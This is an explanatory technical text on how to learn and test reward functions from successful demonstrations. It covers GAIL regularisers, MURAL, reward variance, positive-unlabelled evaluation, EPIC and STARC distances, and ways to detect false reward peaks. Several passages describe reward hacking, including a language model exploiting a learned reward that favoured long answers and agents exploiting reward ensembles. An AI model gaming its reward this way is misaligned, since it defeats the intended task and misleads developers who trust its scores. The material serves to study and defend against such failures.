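Data augmentation widens a peak only in the directions we choose. When we change the brightness of the dial photographs, we assume that lighting is irrelevant, which is true. Rotating them would be a mistake, because a small rotation makes 7 look like 8. The section on PU learning described a robot-lifting task that plain GAIL learned only after the researchers added augmentation.

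Early stopping ends the discriminator's training before the slope becomes a step. In the example with one success at 7, w starts at zero and grows steadily, so stopping at the right moment gives exactly the same discriminator as λ = 0.1. A very low learning rate has a similar effect because it keeps w small for longer.

### Which regulariser works best?

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) concluded that agents that reuse old experience need a limit on the discriminator's slope to reach expert performance efficiently on hard control tasks. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a much larger study, disputes this. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with seven kinds of regularisation and many combinations of other settings.

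Spectral normalisation did best overall, and gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay (a penalty on the weights) did nearly as well. But on the four easiest tasks, which the earlier paper also used, agents did very well without any explicit regulariser. Orsini and colleagues note that the earlier paper tested only one combination of the other settings. Regularisation mattered more for a simulated humanoid and for a robot hand that had to open a door or hammer a nail.

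In the runs without an explicit regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was about 10⁻⁶, at least a hundred times lower than the agent's, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that this low rate had a regularising effect. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the slope has to be limited directly. Orsini and colleagues also found that regularisers interacted strongly with input scaling in some environments, as we'd expect, since a slope limit depends on the units of the inputs.

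Discriminators trained on human demonstrations needed more regularisation than those trained on demonstrations from trained agents. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations, probably because people have more quirks for the discriminator to memorise. For example, a person may pause to think, and the discriminator can then use the pause to recognise the expert. On both tasks with human demonstrations, the PU loss did better than spectral normalisation.

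A more recent comparison in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) gives a different ranking. It tests GAIL on three simplified Atari games, where a score of 0 matches a random agent and 1 matches the expert.

| Regulariser | Asterix | Breakout | Space Invaders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
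| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The entropy bonus discourages scores close to 0 or 1. Weight decay worked best on Asterix and worst on Space Invaders, while spectral normalisation came last on average. Chirra and colleagues took their regulariser settings from Orsini and colleagues' robot tasks, so retuning them for games might change the order. Still, someone starting a new project can't rely on either ranking. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) mentions that spectral normalisation seemed to help in simulation and a weight penalty seemed to help in a real-world experiment, but it did not test either effect rigorously.

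### Flat ground and false peaks

A reward with all its peaks in the right places can still be useless to an agent that starts far from them. With bumps of width 0.3, the reward at 10 is effectively zero, so the agent has to find 7 by luck. This is easy on the click-by-click dial, where random clicks up and down take the agent from 10 to 7 in 12 steps on average. But with ten such dials and a single good combination, a random guess succeeds about once in 26 billion attempts.

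Taking the logarithm of the reward can sometimes create a slope without moving the peaks. For the narrow bumps, the logarithm is about −50 at 10, −22 at 9, −5.6 at 8 and 0 at 7, so the agent gets a clear direction. However, this slope depends on the far tails of the bumps, where we have no data. The tails of a reward learned by a neural network could slope either way.

Chirra and colleagues searched for a better way to turn a discriminator's logit x into a reward. A language model proposed formulas, and the researchers trained an agent with each one and kept those that produced behaviour closest to the expert's. The winner, which they call DAIL, was

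r = 0.5 × σ(x) × (tanh(x) + 1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Nearly random behaviour has a logit of about −2, and behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's has a logit of 0. GAIL gives these rewards of 0.13 and 0.69, whereas DAIL gives 0.002 and 0.25. Both formulas rank individual states identically, but with DAIL an agent gains almost nothing by behaving randomly for a long time. DAIL outperformed GAIL with three of the five regularisation choices. Spectral normalisation averaged 0.80 with DAIL and 0.32 with GAIL, so the best regulariser also depends on the reward formula.

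An agent can stay at a spurious maximum because it hasn't explored enough or because it discounts future rewards too heavily. Suppose it earns 0.8 for each step at setting 9, nothing at 8 and 1 at 7. Moving from 9 to 7 loses 0.8 once and then gains 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.9, those later gains are worth 1.8, so an agent that stays at 9 hasn't explored enough. With γ = 0.7, they are worth only 0.47, so even a perfect planner stays.

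If the false peak is higher than the true one, better exploration leads to a worse result. With bumps of width 1, the reward is 1.77 at 2.5 and 1 at 7, so an agent that explores enough will leave 7, which the owner chose, for 2.5, which the owner never used. This would be a serious mistake if the dial controls a machine that jams between settings.

### How MURAL scores unfamiliar states

*MURAL* uses a maze to show how regularisation can create local optima. Weight decay or early stopping can give a success classifier a slope that leads into a dead end. *MURAL* instead uses conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), which is based on how well a classifier could fit each possible label at a state.

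To score a state s, we first add it to the data as a success, retrain the classifier and record the probability p₁ it gives to "success" at s. We then add s as a failure instead, retrain and record the probability p₀ of "failure". The reward is

r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can easily fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If s is surrounded by failures, a success label is harder to fit, so p₁ is lower. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.95, for example, the reward is 0.17.

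We can work this out exactly when each state has its own separate probability. Suppose s appears G times among the success examples and N times among the agent's states. Adding one success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding one failure gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1), so

r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

This is GAIL's ideal score with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added at every state. On the dial, an agent that started at 10 might get these rewards:

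| Setting | Agent's visits | Success examples | CNML reward | Without the imaginary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | undetermined |

The reward now rises as the setting moves from 10 to 7, because the agent has spent less time at each successive setting. If the agent stays in a dead end, the reward there falls with every visit, so the trap gradually disappears. But the reward at 7 also falls with every visit, because the agent's visits to a good state still count as failures.

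If each state has its own separate probability, this is just a bonus for novelty. A neural network can do better because it produces similar outputs for similar states, so an unfamiliar state that resembles a success gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. But retraining a network twice for every state would take far too long. *MURAL* uses meta-learning to train a network that can approximate each retrained classifier after only one training step.

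The simulated experiments covered two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot hand repositioning an object. *MURAL* learned faster than VICE, which uses an ordinary success classifier, and often ended with better performance. It also generally did at least as well as a hand-designed reward based on straight-line distance. In one maze, VICE's agent got stuck at a place close to the goal in a straight line, while *MURAL*'s agent found a way around. That agent had visited only about 70 per cent of the maze by the end, so it wasn't just looking for new places.

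In a further test that supports this, performance was poor when the researchers added *MURAL*'s classifier to an ordinary success classifier only as a novelty bonus, without success examples. The method still depends on what the classifier treats as similar. For the robot hand, the researchers gave the classifier only the object's position, which removed many irrelevant differences in advance.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

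Language models can face flat ground too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, examine reward models that score a language model's outputs. Developers usually judge these models by accuracy, the share of output pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so Razin and colleagues also measure the reward variance,

Var(r) = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

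where y and y′ are two independent outputs from the language model for the same prompt. The variance is low when the outputs that the model is likely to produce get nearly equal scores.

The dial shows why this matters. Suppose the policy picks 8, 9 or 10 with equal probability, and 7 is best. Reward A gives 1, 0.002, 0.001 and 0 to settings 7, 8, 9 and 10, which is the right order. Reward B gives 1 to both 7 and 8, 0 to 9 and 0.5 to 10, so it gets some comparisons wrong. If the policy has one adjustable number per setting, training changes the number for setting y in proportion to

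π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

For setting 8, this is 0.0003 with reward A and 0.17 with reward B. Reward B, the less accurate of the two, makes the policy move towards 8 about 500 times as fast.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy like the one on the dial and with exact gradients, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. Scaling up all the rewards also raises the variance, so Razin and colleagues keep rewards within a fixed range in the theory and normalise them in the experiments.

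Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a reward model with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward. But high variance doesn't make a reward correct, and a high spurious maximum can also increase the variance.

The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may work poorly for training another. Similarly, the best width for the bumps on the dial depends on which settings the agent is trying. With a width of 0.3, the reward rises from 0.61 at 6.7 to 1 at 7, which gives a strong signal to an agent already close to 7. An agent still trying settings between 9 and 10 needs wider bumps, even though these blur 2 and 3 together.

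## Testing a learned reward without labelled failures

People usually test a learned function on data they kept out of training. When every example is a success, this test misses the most basic failure, the constant reward from the first section, which gives every held-out example the top score.

Held-out successes reveal a reward that is too narrow, such as the GAIL discriminator that had memorised its demonstrations. To detect a reward that is too broad, we need test data that includes some states that aren't good, even if they aren't labelled.

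### Precision from unlabelled states

Suppose we choose a threshold and say that the reward accepts every state scoring above it. Recall is the share of good states it accepts, which we can estimate from held-out successes. Precision is the share of accepted states that are good. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how to calculate precision from unlabelled data when we know the class prior η:

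precision = η × recall / (share of unlabelled states accepted).

The numerator is the share of unlabelled states that are both good and accepted. The constant reward accepts every state, so its precision is η, which is low enough to fail this test unless nearly all the unlabelled states are good.

The result depends heavily on η. Suppose a reward has a recall of 0.9 and accepts 30 per cent of the unlabelled states:

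| | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Share of bad states accepted | 0.15 | 0.04 |

For the same reward and data, two in five accepted states are bad with the lower η, and one in ten with the higher η.

Comparing two rewards is easier than judging one. If we treat all unlabelled states as bad and calculate the AUC (the chance that a success outscores one of them), the result is too low, because some of them are good. Jain and colleagues' correction is

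true AUC = (measured AUC − η/2) / (1 − η).

A measured AUC of 0.8 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.875 if η = 0.2, and 0.93 if η = 0.3. Whatever η is, the reward with the higher measured AUC also has the higher true AUC. So we can pick the better of two rewards without knowing η, but we need η to decide whether it is good enough.

A reward with a high AUC can still be dangerous, because an agent looks for the highest scores. If five of 100 failures score above every success and the rest score below every success, the AUC is 0.95, but an agent that searches well will end up at one of the five. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) estimate a stricter measure in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*. This measure, partial AUC, compares successes only with failures in a chosen part of the ranking. In this example, the partial AUC for the top 5 per cent of failures would be 0.

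The stricter measure also needs η and is more sensitive to small errors in it. With η = 0.2, a threshold that accepts 90 per cent of good states and 5 per cent of bad ones accepts 22 per cent overall. If we wrongly set η to 0.22, we would estimate that the threshold accepts only 2.8 per cent of bad states.

### Failures that look like successes

The data alone can't determine η, so most estimation methods assume irreducibility, meaning that the distribution of bad states isn't a mixture that includes the distribution of good ones. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) point out in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* that this assumption can be false in practice and is generally hard to check.

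Suppose a robot succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and an eighth of its failures look exactly like successes on camera. Those failures make up another 10 per cent of its states, so a method that assumes irreducibility will set η to 0.3. In the table above, we would then report a precision of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6. The test is too optimistic because of the same failures we most need it to catch.

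Hirose and colleagues replace irreducibility with a different assumption. When we already have a clean set of successes, their method needs two measurements that are unrelated among the failures. It subtracts the successes from the unlabelled data for different values of η and looks for the value at which the two measurements are unrelated in the remaining data. They also provide a statistical test of the assumption that needs no labelled failures. Finding two suitable measurements may be difficult with camera images.

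### Fair comparisons of PU methods

Many published tests of PU learning use labelled negatives without drawing attention to it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* and found that researchers often choose training settings using a validation set that includes negatives, which a user with only good examples wouldn't have.

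They tried two substitutes. One is the measured AUC described above. The other is

2η × recall + (share of unlabelled items rejected),

which is the true accuracy plus η. Since η is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the highest value also has the highest accuracy, apart from sampling error.

On one image task, choosing settings with this formula instead of true labels lowered the accuracy of the clipped PU loss only slightly, from 82.4 to 82.0 per cent. But the accuracy of another method, Holistic-PU, fell from 81.8 to 50.2 per cent, because the chosen version accepted almost every image. No method was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

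Wang and colleagues also found that it is easy to use the wrong proportion of successes, η, with robot data. Suppose 30 per cent of a robot's recorded states are successes, and an engineer removes half of those successes to use as positive examples. Only about 18 per cent of the remaining states are then successes. If we test a reward on the remaining states but still use η = 0.3, a reported precision of 0.9 corresponds to a true precision of 0.53. Putting the positive examples back into the unlabelled set fixes this. In the image task, the same correction during training raised the accuracy of the clipped PU method from 82.0 to 85.5 per cent.

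### Ranking runs and ordering frames

People can also watch pairs of runs and say which is better, without labelling either one a failure. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward puts in the same order as people do. Tian and colleagues used this measure and found that robot reward models did little better than chance on tool use.

The choice of pairs limits what this test can find. A reward that ranks existing runs accurately may still misrank behaviour that appears only after an agent has trained on it. Adding up the reward at each step, as Tian and colleagues do, can also favour long runs. A robot that hovers at 60 per cent progress for 200 steps collects 120 points, while one that finishes steadily in 100 steps collects about 50.

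Another common test, value-order correlation, needs no human judgements. It measures the rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames in a video of an expert. The correlation is 1 if the value rises with every frame. The constant reward fails because it doesn't order the frames. But a value that only tracked elapsed time would score 1, and so would a reward that rises as the dial turns from 10 to 7 and keeps rising as it turns on to 0.

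Tian and colleagues object that this correlation doesn't measure how a robot carries out the task. Expert videos contain few collisions or spills, so a reward can score well even if it doesn't fall when one happens. The test can also reject a correct reward. If the reward is 0 for nine frames and 1 in the tenth, when the task is complete, the correlation is only 0.52.

### Distances between reward functions

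In a simulator, we may know the true reward and can compare the learned one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because rescaling or shaping a reward changes its numbers without changing the best behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance to ignore such differences. It first replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for a move from s to s′ with

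R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are independent random states. If we add shaping to R, the changes to these four terms cancel out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the learned reward. This limit is only useful if the moves used to compute the distance include those the optimised agent will make.

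To show why, they designed a maze reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way place, where it is higher than at the goal. They also tested several learned rewards, including AIRL's, by training new agents on each. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance on random moves | On expert moves | On a mixture | New agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
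| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to known rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks perfect when tested on the expert's moves, yet it trains one of the worst agents. Testing it on a mixture of expert and random moves reveals the problem, because the expert moves lead around the wall and the random ones then stray from the path to the goal. A set of demonstrations lets us fill in only the expert column, where the problem doesn't show.

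Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that also take account of how actions work in a particular environment. One version converts each reward to

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the value function of a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. This is the policy's advantage function, as in the section on locally optimal demonstrations. The method then scales both converted rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it limits the worst possible loss from both above and below.

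Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Distances estimated from samples can be much less accurate. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for an unrelated random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward, so they ranked the rewards correctly despite being inaccurate.

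STARC's result also depends on the environment. The true reward and the shaped reward from the rewired-dial example are equivalent under STARC with the original dial, but not with the rewired dial, because there the shaped reward favours turning the wrong way. We should therefore compute STARC in the environment where the agent will work.

Neither distance solves the problem for someone who has only good examples and no true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in rewards that belong to a large group in agreement. But if every method learned from the same successes, they may all make the same mistake. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also notes that an exact EPIC calculation needs every possible move, which is feasible only in small environments.

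### A small error and a bad agent

Mirage is an example of a general problem. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues prove that even if a learned reward function has low average error on its training distribution, an agent that optimizes it can still perform badly.

The proof starts with a bad policy that spends its time in states that are rare in the data. We leave the learned reward correct everywhere else and raise it in those states until the bad policy scores highest. The rare states contribute little to the average error, but an agent optimised for this reward spends its time in them.

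Suppose the true reward is 1 when the dial is at 7 and 0 elsewhere, and the dial is at 10 in one of every 1,000 observations. If the learned reward is 1.1 at 10 and correct everywhere else, its average error over those observations is only 0.0011. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will choose 10 every time and earn no true reward.

A small enough error would rule this out. If the average error were below 0.0005, the learned reward at 10 would have to be below 0.5, and the reward at 7 would be nearly correct if 7 is common in the data. But the required error depends on how often the rarest state that matters occurs. If the dial were at 10 only once in a million observations, an average error of 0.0000011 would allow the same failure. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can remain even when a penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy.

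### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Not every error in a learned reward makes the agent worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026) examines policy gradient training, the usual method for language models. As in Razin and colleagues' analysis, training pushes each output up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

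Training lowers the probability of an output that scores below the average, so a somewhat wrong reward for that output usually makes little difference. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect, because the update is close to zero.

This last result is compatible with the example of the dial at 10 because the two concern different amounts of searching. Fluri and colleagues consider an agent that finds the best policy for the learned reward, while Shang and colleagues consider a policy trained for a limited time. The initial probability that Shang and colleagues can tolerate shrinks exponentially as training time grows. A false peak may therefore do no harm in a short training run but ruin a longer one.

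Some errors in the learned reward even help. Suppose the true reward is 1 at setting 7, 0.8 at 9 and −1 elsewhere. The agent starts by choosing 9 20 per cent of the time, 7 1 per cent of the time, and the other settings equally often. The average reward is −0.62, so the push towards 9 is 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.28, while the push towards 7 is only 0.016. The agent moves towards 9, and the probability of 7 falls at first even though 7 is the best setting.

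If the learned reward wrongly gives 9 a score of −1, training raises only the probability of 7, so the agent learns to choose 7 without the delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long when the best output starts with a low enough probability. Their proof assumes exact gradients and outputs with unrelated features. When good and mediocre outputs have similar features, making one more likely can also make the other more likely.

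They found a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints at once. When each constraint earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. In other cases, partial credit helped and the stricter reward failed, so the better choice depends on what the model can already do.

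Shang and colleagues then changed ranking accuracy so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error when all the worse outputs score below the average reward. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. Ranking accuracy is useful for finding mistakes, but it is a poor predictor of how well a trained agent will do.

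### What the reward responds to

We can also check whether a reward responds to the right things. With the dial photographs, we can change only the lighting, then move only the dial. The score should change only when the dial moves. This test requires only a feature that we know is irrelevant, not a labelled failure.

For a neural network, a saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the score most. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied these maps to learned rewards in simple grid worlds and Atari games. In one grid world, where the agent was supposed to reach a goal block, the map suggested that the learned reward relied on a misleading cue. Adding a second goal block distorted the reward, but the reward still trained a good policy. In another modified version of the grid world, the same reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

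A suspicious map is therefore a reason to test the reward in a changed environment, but it does not prove that the reward will fail. Knowing what to look for is harder. Wiliński and colleagues did not discover that their frozen reward favoured long answers until a language model had exploited it.

### Training a new agent

A more demanding test is to freeze the reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the agents that had trained alongside the two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The new agents scored −27.3 and −30.7. The original agents had learned to stay in areas where the reward was reliable, but the new ones had to start outside those areas.

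McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this problem with rewards learned from comparisons between short runs. In the simulated running task HalfCheetah, they trained the original agent for between 1 million and 8 million steps while the reward was being learned. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse.

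With the longest training, nearly all the compared runs were already good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward was then learned from too little data on how to get from bad behaviour to good. If they are right, rewards learned only from successes should be especially prone to this failure, although the experiment didn't test any such rewards.

In a smaller environment with two rooms, an agent was supposed to stay in one of them. A single reward network sometimes gave false high scores in the other room, where there was little data, and some new agents earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks lowered these false peaks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. Combining networks won't always work, since Xu and Denil found that their agents still exploited the reward even when they took the lowest of several predictions.

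The length of training is part of the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained agents with new random seeds on rewards that human feedback had corrected. The rewards generally kept working, even with longer training, but the paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the correction. A reward that works only for a certain training time may be useful, but its highest peak could still be false.

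Without a true reward, somebody has to watch the new agent or measure the outcome in another way, as Wolf and colleagues tried to do with patients' survival times. The runs with the highest learned rewards are worth watching first, because one bad run among them is enough to reveal a false peak.

When the new agent behaves badly, we should compare its score under the learned reward with that of the demonstrations. If the agent scores lower, it has failed to optimise the reward, perhaps because it is stuck at a local maximum. If it scores higher, the learned reward wrongly ranks the bad behaviour above the demonstrations. We can also start another agent from the successful demonstrations. If it leaves them for worse behaviour, the learned reward is wrong, because it rose as the behaviour got worse.

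Good behaviour in one environment doesn't prove that the learned reward is correct either. Suppose the owner prefers 7, then 8, then 2, but the learned reward ranks 2 above 8. Every agent will choose 7, and the mistake will appear only when 7 is unavailable.

### An order for the tests

It is sensible to start with the cheap tests, since a reward that fails one of them isn't worth training an agent on.

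| Test | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|
| 1. Score held-out successes | The reward has memorised its examples or recognises only some kinds of success |
| 2. Calculate precision for every plausible η | The reward accepts too much; if it passes only for the highest values of η, the result is undecided |
| 3. Change irrelevant features, such as the lighting | The reward depends on something other than the task |
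| 4. Check the order of frames in expert videos | The reward may give little guidance before the end, or may simply be sparse |
| 5. Measure how much the reward varies over the starting agent's behaviour | The agent will probably learn slowly, even if the reward is accurate |
| 6. Compare with people's rankings of the agent's own runs | The reward misses differences in quality that people notice |
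| 7. Train several new agents and watch their highest-scoring runs | The reward has a false peak, or the optimiser is stuck, depending on the learned reward they earn |
| 8. Repeat the training in a changed environment | The reward has confused a means with an end, or contains shaping that no longer fits |

In a simulator with a known true reward, developers can run EPIC or STARC before the seventh test, using moves from both experts and random agents. Any bad runs from the new agents give developers labelled failures, which they can use to improve the reward. They should then train another set of agents, because correcting one false peak may leave another as the highest.
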